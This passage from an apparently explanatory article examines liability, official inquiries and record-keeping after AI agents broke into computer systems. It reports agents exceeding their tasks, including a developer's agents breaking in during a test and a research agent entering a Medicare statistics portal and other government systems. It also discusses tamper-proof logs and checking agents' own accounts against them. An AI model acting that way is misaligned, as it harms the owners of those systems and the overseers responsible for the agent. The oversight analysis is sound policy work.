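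Many American courts restrict negligence claims when the loss is purely financial, which could exclude much of what a hacked company spends on investigating the breach and replacing credentials. The hacking law lets victims sue for some of these costs, but they must then prove the required knowledge or intent.

A recent California law generally prevents defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing, as a defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it, so the law does not make a developer liable for every step an agent takes.

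### The official inquiries

Kash Patel, the FBI director, told a congressional hearing in September that the bureau should pursue people who create such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that it could not punish someone who had built a model lawfully if a criminal then altered it. His remarks did not address the main case, in which the developer's own agents broke in during a test and nobody had stolen or altered the model. Attorney General Todd Blanche said, less specifically, that his department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violated criminal law. By 24 September the FBI had not announced an investigation into any of the incidents.

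Patel was answering questions from Senator Josh Hawley, who had opened a congressional investigation. On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI laboratories were asking for an exemption from future liability and that he opposed it.

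In Australia, Parliament has begun an inquiry into the agent that entered a Medicare statistics portal, according to Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it*. The agent, which was supposed to be researching public healthcare spending, also reached three other government systems. The portal held aggregate statistics, not individual claims, so the government's complaint is largely about OpenAI's late notification. Legislators can investigate that delay without establishing whether anyone at OpenAI intended or foresaw the break-in.

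### The records each body needs

A legislature, a court and a victim need overlapping but different evidence. Legislators overseeing a military operation need the authorised scope, the test results and prompt notice of anything outside that scope. In a criminal trial, prosecutors need evidence of what particular employees knew, so records of when people received alerts and intervened may matter more than the agent's actions. A negligence claimant needs the test results too, because they show which risks the developer had measured. The victim of a break-in first needs the complete action log, to find out what the agent read, changed or left behind.

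All of them need to know which version of the policy was running. Otherwise a developer could defend an agent with test results from an earlier version. For a language-model agent, the record should also include the instructions, the tools and the state of any safety filters, because each can change the agent's behaviour while the weights stay the same.

Some rules already require parts of this record:

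| Record | Existing requirement | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised scope | A US statute approves some operations in advance, against four countries | Laws that specify permitted settings, adversaries and effects (Deeks) |
| Test results | US military testers must keep them for cyber tools the instruction covers | Access for legislators or an independent commission (Deeks) |
| Policy version | US military testing covers the management of a tool's configuration | Reports to legislators on the types of autonomous tool in use (Deeks) |
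| Complete action log | None in the US testing instruction | Detailed logs that the agent cannot alter (lawyers and engineers in Live Science) |
| Human interventions | US commanders must document any tests they waive | Human approval before sensitive actions (Live Science) |
| Notification times | 48 hours to congressional committees for some US cyber operations | Reports to more committees, about operations against any country (Deeks) |

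The testing instruction binds the US military, but it is Pentagon policy, which the department can change without asking Congress. A separate Pentagon rule requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule took effect on 8 September. These records would help someone investigating a cyber tool that AI had partly written, but the rule does not cover what an agent does during an operation.

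Of the records that the law does not clearly require, complete action logs are the most important. Everett Lupton, a lawyer quoted by Live Science, recommends detailed logs because nobody can watch every action as it happens. Loris Degioanni, the founder of a security company, adds that the logs must come from a source the agent cannot modify, and that investigators should compare them with the agent's own account. Having both the operator's log and the victim's log would be better still, because neither side could then easily leave something out.

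Laws on notifying victims also fit these incidents poorly. Under the European Union's data protection law, an organisation normally has 72 hours to tell its regulator about a breach of personal data. This duty falls mainly on the organisation that holds the data, which may not know that an agent has entered its systems. A breach involving only aggregate statistics would not normally count. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report some serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. These incidents are narrowly defined and include, for example, a loss of control that causes death or injury. Even when a developer reports an incident to the state, the victim may not be told.

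American courts can penalise a party that destroys relevant records once it should expect a lawsuit, but this does not oblige anyone to create logs. The duty to preserve records may also begin too late, because a company that learns of an intrusion months afterwards may already have deleted its logs.
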